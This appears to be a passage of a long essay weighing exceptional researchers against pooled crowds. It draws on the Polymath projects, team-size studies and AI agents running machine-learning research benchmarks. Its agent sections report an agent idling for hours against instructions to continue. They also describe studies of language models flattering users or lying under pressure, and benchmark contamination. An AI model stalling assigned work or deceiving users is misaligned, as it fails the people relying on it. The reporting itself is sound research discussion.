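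Now suppose that one researcher's ideas are two standard deviations better on average than other researchers' and vary just as much. The best of her ten ideas will average 2 + 1.54, or 3.54, standard deviations above the others' mean. A crowd would need about 3,000 ideas to match that, or about 300 people with ten ideas each. If her ideas were one standard deviation better, the crowd would need about 110 ideas, and if they were half a standard deviation better, 30.

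The assumption of a normal distribution favours the exceptional researcher. If a few ideas are vastly more valuable than the rest, having more ideas helps more. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the value of the best idea grows with the square root of the number of ideas. It would then take only 25 average people to match a researcher whose ideas were all five times as valuable.

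The calculation also assumes that somebody can pick out the best idea. Suppose instead that people choose the idea that looks best, and that the correlation between how good an idea looks and how good it is equals r. The chosen idea will then have an average quality of

m + r × E

where m is the average quality of the source's ideas and E is the expected best of that many average ideas (1.54 for ten, for example).

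| Source of the ideas | Perfect recognition (r = 1) | Poor recognition (r = 0.5) | Random choice (r = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 average ideas | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100 average ideas | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 average ideas | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 10 ideas from the better researcher | 3.54 | 2.77 | 2 |

Poor recognition halves the crowd's gain from having many ideas. The better researcher loses much less, because even an idea she picks at random is good. With r at 0.5, a crowd would need nearly 40 million average ideas to match her ten. A correlation of 0.5 may be too high for judgements of written proposals, since experienced researchers who judged such proposals agreed only slightly more often than chance before discussing them.

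Repeating experiments can raise the correlation. Suppose a single test run gives r = 0.5 because luck affects the result. Averaging 12 runs of each test raises r to about 0.89, which reduces the number of ideas the crowd needs to match the researcher from 40 million to a little over 7,000. At three dollars a run, a crowd could test 1,000 ideas 12 times each for $36,000. If each run cost a million dollars, the same tests would cost $12 billion, while testing her ten ideas would cost $120 million. So the crowd does best where tests are cheap, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, and the person with better ideas becomes more valuable as tests get more expensive.

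Repeating a small test removes only the effect of luck. If a method behaves differently in a small model and a large one, running the small test 12 times will give the same misleading result each time.

### The Polymath projects

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician with a Fields Medal, asked on his blog whether many mathematicians could solve a problem together by posting small thoughts as they had them. He chose a theorem about noughts and crosses in many dimensions. On a board three squares wide with enough dimensions, nobody can fill even a small fixed fraction of the squares without completing a line. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced methods from another area, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. He started the project on 1 February and announced on 10 March that the group had probably succeeded. The participants wrote more than 1,000 mathematical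 comments, and a timeline of the project listed notable contributions by 23 people.

Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) found that a small percentage of participants in the Polymath Project wrote most of the content, but that almost all participants contributed something highly influential. They also found that leadership was important to the project's success. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) covers five Polymath projects that led to published papers, each with between 57 and 199 contributors. In most of them, the most active tenth wrote about 80 per cent of the posts, or about 36 times as many per person as the other contributors. But occasional contributors sometimes supplied the new ideas.

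The number of posts someone wrote is a poor measure of how much they contributed, since a person who checks every detail will write more than a person who makes one decisive suggestion. Under the best-only calculation, we would expect occasional visitors to have a good idea now and then. But these visitors were not average, since most people who can follow such a discussion have had years of training. The leaders included Gowers and Terence Tao, two of the best-known mathematicians in the world.

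The project on gaps between prime numbers combined all three kinds of work. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. His argument had several parts, and improving any of them lowered this bound. Specialists could therefore work on different parts at the same time, and within months a Polymath project led by Tao had reduced the bound to 4,680. That November James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, used a different method to reach 600. Tao had independently found much the same method. The Polymath participants then used it to lower the bound to 246.

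Both changes of method came from people working alone, and the group was very good at improving their methods. This fits the view that a few people set the direction. But Tao discovered the second one independently, which suggests that it would have happened anyway.

A group's work can also help an individual solve a problem later. In 2010 a Polymath project worked on a question by Paul Erdős about sequences of +1 and −1. If you add up every second term, or every third term, and so on, can the running totals all stay within some fixed limit? The project stopped without an answer. In 2015 Tao proved that they can't. He used a simplification that the participants had found, a new theorem by two other mathematicians, and a reader's suggestion on his blog that Erdős's question might be related to another problem. One person had to understand all of this to finish the proof, but that proof depended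 on the others' work.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and the team played whichever move got the most votes, even without a majority. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten an internet crowd that chose its moves by vote. So for Kasparov's game the organisers allowed a day for each move, opened a discussion board and hired four young analysts to recommend moves.

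Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst who was already the American women's champion, found the World Team's tenth move, which nobody had played in any recorded game. She persuaded another analyst to recommend it too, and it won 53 per cent of the vote. Krush then maintained a tree of possible continuations, which she updated with suggestions from the discussion board and any refutations. Much stronger players began sending her their ideas. On the eighteenth move the other three analysts all recommended the same move, but voters preferred Krush's recommendation, an idea from the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, by 43 per cent to 35. Her choice won every vote from the tenth move to the fiftieth.

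Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

The vote itself probably contributed little. Only the best suggestion matters when choosing a move, and the tree helped the team recognise good moves because anyone with a chess program could look for a flaw in a suggestion. But moves also have to serve a plan, and Krush kept the team's plan coherent. On the fifteenth and sixteenth moves the analysts recommended four different moves, and a crowd that switched between their plans might have ended up in a worse position than if it had followed any one of them.

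This is only one game, and the World lost it. Having a day per move and extensive computer analysis may have helped the amateurs more than Kasparov, who also consulted other grandmasters at times. Still, the game suggests that a well-organised group can play far above the level of most of its members without quite matching the best individual. It also shows that organising the group takes a rare skill, distinct from playing strength.

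### Small teams and large ones

Scientists increasingly work in teams. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones (the economist who studied the burden of knowledge) and Brian Uzzi reported on 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Over 45 years the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Papers by teams were cited more than papers by single authors, and the gap widened. Teams had also become more likely to produce the most highly cited papers, once a strength of people working alone.

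A citation count doesn't distinguish a paper that starts something new from one that completes something old. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tried to separate the two with an index of disruption,

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If later researchers cite a paper and ignore what it built on, D is close to 1. If they always cite it along with its sources, D is −1.

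Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell as teams grew in more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and other people took longer to notice their results. About two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist on similar subjects, so differences in who joins small teams don't fully explain it.

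*Nature* published a later version of their work in 2019, and it is often cited in defence of individual insight. It provides very little evidence about machine learning. Computer and information technology was one of the few disciplines where the pattern did not hold. The data on papers also covered only journals, whereas computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, including the papers on the Transformer and residual networks.

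Other researchers then disputed the general result. Over the decades, teams grew, but so did reference lists, and a long reference list lowers D because it gives later authors more chances to cite one of the same sources. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, allowed for such changes and found that disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between 2 authors and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they considered noise-level.

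Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in defense of the original finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reproduced the positive effect of team size but attributed it to counting only the first five years of citations, which is too short for work that people are slow to notice. When they counted ten years or more, small teams again scored higher on disruption.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran every combination of the two sides' methods that they considered defensible. In 58 of the 60 versions, larger teams were less disruptive. On average, the difference between a team of two and a team of seven was about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, while the gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was about 30 per cent of a standard deviation. Some of that gap may be luck, but the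 choice of author seems to matter more than the number of authors. Their sample came from 2000 to 2005, mostly in the natural sciences and medicine.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) reopened the question this month with 47 million papers. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the reference lists were about as long as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, regardless of how many years of citations they counted. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better than the old one at identifying prize-winning work in six collections, including papers that won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards.

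The new index may have its own bias towards popular papers. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations, one of its references has 100, and 50 later papers cite both. The paper scores 0.86 against that reference. If it had only 10 citations, one of them from a paper that also cites the reference, it would score 0.07. Larger teams and prize-winning papers both get more citations, so the index may partly measure popularity. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references can't explain how well the index identifies prize-winning papers. They don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

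After seven years, researchers still disagree about whether the effect of team size is positive or negative, and most estimates of it are small. An author count also can't show whether ten people pooled their insights or carried out one person's idea. These studies therefore give little support to the view that small groups are essential, and not much more to the view that large teams have replaced them.

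### Whether alignment researchers' efforts add up

Nate Soares has made a stronger claim about the small field of AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a 2023 post on LessWrong, Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. By his account, each new researcher with an original vision sets off in a new direction, so Paul Christiano's arrival did little to speed up Yudkowsky's research, and later arrivals did little to speed up either of them. He thought helpers might roughly double the speed of a researcher with a vision. He didn't consider this pattern unhealthy, but concluded that the field would need a lot of time because hiring could not make up for lost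 years.

In the terms used here, Soares thinks that each research programme is chained and that the programmes are best-only with respect to one another. Extra programmes are still useful on that view. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 20 will succeed 64 per cent of the time. But if a successful programme takes 15 years, adding more programmes doesn't shorten the wait.

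Soares's claim that visionaries don't stack is partly true by definition, because he counts people as visionaries if they set off in their own direction and as helpers if they join someone else's programme. A field could progress rapidly because most newcomers joined existing programmes and added to them, and its visionaries still wouldn't stack. His evidence is his impression of a few people he knew, and nobody has measured whether he is right.

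Early AI researchers were about as divided as Soares's visionaries until shared benchmarks made their efforts easier to combine. Alignment researchers who run experiments on existing models can already reuse one another's code and results. Soares could answer that nobody yet knows how to test the hardest part of alignment, and that benchmarks for the easier parts won't help with it.

In a 2013 comment on *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Soares's institute, listed as an open question how far people could work on alignment in parallel. He expected to learn the answer mostly by doing the research.

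### How much a shallower field helps

Work in which each step builds on the last is easier to share in a shallow field, because people need less time to understand one another's results. Suppose a problem has ten steps that must be found in order, and one person working alone takes a month on average to find each, or ten months in total. If ten people search independently, whoever finds a step can start on the next one immediately, but the others need half a month to understand it before they can join in. The group finishes in about 4.2 months. A group of 100 takes about 3.6 months, so the 90 extra people save less than three weeks. If the others needed only a day to understand each step, ten people would take about 38 days and 100 people about 12.

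Much of machine learning is closer to the second case, since people can build on a speedrun record without fully understanding it. In mathematics, absorbing a result often takes more than half a month. The Polymath projects avoided this delay partly by having people post small steps, which are quicker to absorb than a finished paper, and partly by attracting people who already knew the subject.

Experiments that are easy to run probably help a crowd even more than a short training period for its members, because they let the crowd find its best idea without relying on anyone's taste. The two often go together, but not always. Computer-checked proofs make ideas easier to verify in a field that takes a long time to learn, while very large model training runs make ideas expensive to test in a field that takes less time to learn.

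Shallow fields also have a disadvantage in pooling, because people who have read the same few papers tend to have the same ideas. If half of the variation in the quality of a crowd's ideas comes from something they all share, such as a fashionable approach that may or may not be good, the best of 1,000 ideas averages only 2.29 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of 55 independent ideas. A mathematician from a distant specialism may need months to understand a problem, but is more likely to bring something new to it.

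So pooling should work very well for small models, where almost anyone can test an idea, and less well for the largest ones. A crowd can still supply ideas for those, but a laboratory has to decide which few to test at full scale. A laboratory that can afford only a few large runs is much like the case in the table where recognition was poor and the better researcher kept most of her advantage. Using several judges with different backgrounds might partly make up for the poor recognition.

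## What AI agents that do machine learning research show

AI agents offer a way to test how far machine learning research can get without exceptional people. A current language model has been trained on far more machine learning papers than any person could read, and a company can run thousands of copies of it day and night. These agents should be able to make progress if it takes only broad knowledge and many trials, but they should get stuck if it takes rare insight.

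AI agents are an imperfect test of whether progress depends on rare individual insight. Copies of one model have had the same training, so a thousand of them probably have less varied ideas than a thousand people. Agents can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with insight. In 2025, for example, they often failed to carry out ideas that people had already explained to them.

### Reproducing known ideas

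*MLRC-Bench* (2025) tested agents on machine learning research problems. In some runs, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o also received a good idea from a leading paper or a top contestant's report, but this did not consistently improve its results.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the NanoGPT speedrun into an exam. They took 19 steps from one record to the next, gave an agent the older program and asked it to make the program faster. The score was the share of the human speedup that the agent recovered,

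(t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

where each t is a training time. An agent that recovered 1.3 minutes of the 6.5 that Muon saved, for example, would score 20 per cent.

Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 20 attempts per run, across 6,840 runs of about ten hours each. Some runs included hints, which ranged from an outline of the new code to a short paper about it. Without hints, no model recovered more than 20 per cent of the human gains on average. Hints helped, but the agents still struggled to match the records. According to the slides for the conference talk *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), performance fell sharply when the best agent attempted the records as one cumulative sequence.

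An agent that struggles even when given a description of the answer is failing at implementation, so these results provide little evidence about whether the ideas were hard to find.

### Whether varied ideas help

If breadth drives progress, agents that try more kinds of ideas should do better. Late in 2025 a team from Meta and two universities tested this on MLE-bench, a set of 75 contests from the data science site Kaggle. They ran six language models inside two agent programs and repeated each combination 10 to 20 times, for 11,000 runs in total. According to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), the study found that agents with more diverse ideas tended to score higher. But a stronger model may both have more varied ideas and write better code, so the correlation alone doesn't show that variety causes success.

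Two later results are mixed on whether wider exploration helps. In *FML-bench* (2025), among agent programs using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When different models ran in the same program, diversity was not decisive, because reasoning and coding ability also mattered. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents' search strategies on 18 research tasks, using the same underlying software for each. Neither the diversity of an agent's solutions nor the compute it used was associated with its final score. Agents that improved early and explored in a focused direction did better.

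The 2026 comparison also found that always refining the current best solution tended to work well where improvements were plentiful, while broader search worked better where they were scarce. That may explain some of the disagreement. It also fits the history of language models, in which people found many refinements by working on the Transformer but had to look beyond the LSTM to find the Transformer. The evidence is thin because the comparison covered only six agents and a fixed number of steps.

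### Low apples and high apples

By early 2026 agents were improving programs that skilled people had already worked on. In March, Karpathy had an agent tune the training of a small language model on one chip, in trials of about five minutes each. Over two days it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking, and many were adjustments to settings.

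Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for results like this. They treat the possible improvements to a program as apples on a tree. People can find any apple, but an agent can reach only those below a certain height, which make up a fraction λ of the total. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

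where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find the remaining apples. Both can pick the low apples in the first term, but only humans can pick the high ones in the second.

Suppose an agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples and, for the same money, finds them ten times as fast as a person would. If one unit of money buys enough human work to find 26 per cent of the apples, the shares picked are as follows.

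| Units of money spent | All on the agent | All on people | One unit on the agent, the rest on people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 26% | 38% |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | 54% |
| 3 | 40% | 59% | 66% |

The first unit of an agent's work is a better buy than a person's, but the second is nearly worthless. One agent can therefore match one person even when two agents can't match two people. In the model, a laboratory should use an agent until its returns fall to the human level and then go back to paying people, who make progress at the same proportional rate as before. A stronger AI model can reach a higher level and produces another burst of gains.

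Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one that an agent can pick, so high apples needn't require genius. Some may only take patience or a larger computer. They also warn that their estimates are rough. In one passage they estimate that agents could add about a week of professional work in March 2026, and in another about a month.

### Ten thousand training runs

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks on a separate track of the speedrun. Contestants on this track can change only the optimizer, its settings and the model's starting values, and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Claude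 Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the best human entry, which took 2,990.

The company also ran a session in which the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check. None of those ideas improved on the baseline. By the last session, human contestants had overtaken the agents' earlier results, and the agents built on this newer work. Claude Code's winning entry included Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published. The agent found this variant only because the staff restarted it, which led it to look at new submissions.

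Some of the trouble was poor experimental technique. When the agents tried a new optimizer, they didn't always retune basic settings such as the size of the training steps, and Codex sometimes stopped runs too early, so they may have rejected good ideas, including some of their own. Claude Code also repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions, despite being told to continue, and was idle for about 22 hours in its first session.

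The failed novelty session would be stronger evidence if people did much better under similar conditions, but most of the changes the Yale students tried in the main speedrun failed too. Prime Intellect also describes its setup as rough and its result as a lower bound on what agents can do.

### What an agent's improvements are worth

In July METR estimated the monetary value of agents' contributions to the main speedrun. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

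To estimate how much work improvements took people, METR interviewed two prolific contestants, who recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 per cent improvement. METR combined this with estimates from a language model that had read the code changes, and estimated that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each and started them from the March 2026 record.

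Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5 per cent faster, with an expenditure horizon of about $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster, with a horizon of about $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer thought that most of the ideas from the two best models were acceptable, but that the agents had mostly explored changes that were not very novel.

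The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what people would need to spend to gain 1 per cent. If they needed only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The actual improvement of 1.5 per cent is more certain. METR estimates that a person would need about three working days to achieve it, which is less than either of Cunningham and Shetty's figures. But the starting program already contained some improvements by agents, and the apple-picking model predicts that a new agent would find less to improve in such a program.

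The model fits METR's results fairly well. The agents made quick early gains, and then further spending produced less and less. Each 1 per cent of human progress cost about the same as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, as the model assumes. Stronger AI models also made larger gains than weaker ones. But the newest AI models' gains kept growing slowly as spending reached thousands of dollars, so METR may not have found their limit.

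Prime Intellect's run fits the apple-picking model less well. In the model, human work only removes apples, but in the contest a human contestant's new optimizer added some by giving the agents new settings to tune. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries can add apples, but leave this out for simplicity. It matters here because one person's idea is worth more if, besides its own gain, it lets agents find many small ones.

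### Research questions without a score

All these experiments gave the agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the personalities that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when a model's incoming data no longer resemble its training data. Agents running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

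The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had more trouble testing and pursuing ideas than coming up with them. The human researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and soon dropped the ambitious ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

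Other AI models reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the authors, including one about the choice of data. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent program, had similar problems in a second test on one of the questions, but it used up its credit in just over two days.

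Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's weaknesses. It covers only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. It also lacks a human comparison. The original researchers spent months on their papers, and a good doctoral student with six days might also have written something they would reject.

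Even if the agents' failure was entirely real, it isn't evidence that research needs rare people. Thousands of researchers publish at NeurIPS every year, and many of them know when to distrust a small dataset or abandon an approach.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Anthropic has published the most favourable results for agents. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes using agents to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A news site article, *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on getting a weak model to train a stronger one. They recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap, against 23 per cent for human researchers. These figures are second-hand.

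The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is better documented. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models that public benchmarks can measure, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. Five agents running Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent could read the others' results and, for every attempt, train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety and a published paper on one of the problems spent up to eight hours developing a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the problems, and the research team implemented those ideas.

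The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 per cent.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Only the agents could see a score and try again. They also had about 150 scored methods per problem, against about four human ideas. If every idea came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only about 1.03. The agents could have won even if their typical idea was a good deal worse. Making more attempts is still a real advantage, and agents can afford many more of them. The team paid its researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run,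 not counting the chips.

Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new agent runs a human idea to start from, and the results were similar to those of 30 runs that chose their own direction. This is probably because the 2026 agents could find equally good ideas themselves. Human ideas had not consistently helped the 2025 agents in MLRC-Bench either, but probably because those agents often couldn't make good use of an idea.

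The agents mostly found their methods in published research. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of a technique from a 2023 paper. When the team removed the agents' initial survey of earlier work, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, although this was a single run. The agents relied on researchers' published work even though they didn't need a researcher to direct them.

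The team also had a language model reject proposals that weren't original enough. On the two problems where they did this, the winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas and performed at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test of behaviour, one did much better than the ordinary agents' method and the other did worse. These results are more encouraging than Prime Intellect's novelty session, perhaps because fewer people had tuned these small models for these benchmarks than had tuned optimizers for the speedrun, which left more easy improvements to find.

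### Why the record may mislead

Agents' training data may already include the improvements they are asked to find. METR started some early runs from a November 2024 speedrun record, but excluded them from its main evidence because the models seemed to have learned about later records in training. Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that it would apply known improvements and named a later record. A newer model might therefore do far better on the 2025 speedrunning benchmark without being any better at research. METR's main runs avoided this problem by starting from a recent record, but nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they train their models on the speedrun itself.

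People also hear more about successes than failures. Some developers submit papers to conferences without telling the reviewers that AI wrote them. If each paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success to announce. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell how many papers a developer tried. The total is known for AI Scientist-v2. One of its three submissions to a 2025 workshop scored above the acceptance threshold.

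Humans often steer the work too. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times. Most of these were only checks, but an early one told the agents to keep beating each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten the starting point. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. In Anthropic's study, people chose the problems and the benchmarks, and those choices may have required much of the research taste.

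Other problems make agents look worse than they are. Many of the experiments used general-purpose software that their designers considered inefficient or unreliable. The models also go out of date quickly. The summer's experiments used models older than GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on FrontierMath. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited its AI research abilities.

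### What each side can claim

People who credit many small contributions can argue that wide reading and many small trials now produce real improvements without an exceptional researcher choosing each one. An AI-assisted project holds the latest reported record in the main speedrun. Agents also seem to gain from pooling their results, as this view predicts. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's findings, the share of the gap they closed on one problem fell from 23 to 17 per cent, again in a single run.

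People who credit exceptional researchers can argue that the agents have mostly tuned and recombined other people's ideas. Cunningham and Shetty describe two speedrun records by AI systems that saved about 1 per cent each, whereas Muon saved 21 per cent. Research on idea generation has found a similar weakness. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* found that the ideas of The AI Scientist, a well-known system, were among the most feasible it measured, but with GPT-5.4 they were also the least original. The paper's own system proposed more novel methods than The AI Scientist, so some of the weakness may come from how developers set agents up.

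The agents' failure to find something like Muon in a few weeks isn't strong evidence that they can't, though, since human contestants produced only one such breakthrough in nearly two years. The experiments also used small models, where an idea like the Transformer shows little of its advantage. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to struggle most with the initial training of large models because testing a change at full scale is expensive, but a brilliant person would face the same expense.

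A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before October 2024, give it the speedrun program of that time and see whether it invents something like Muon. If it did, that would be good evidence that broad knowledge and many trials can replace the insight behind the contest's best idea. This test wouldn't work with today's leading models, because their training data already includes text about Muon.
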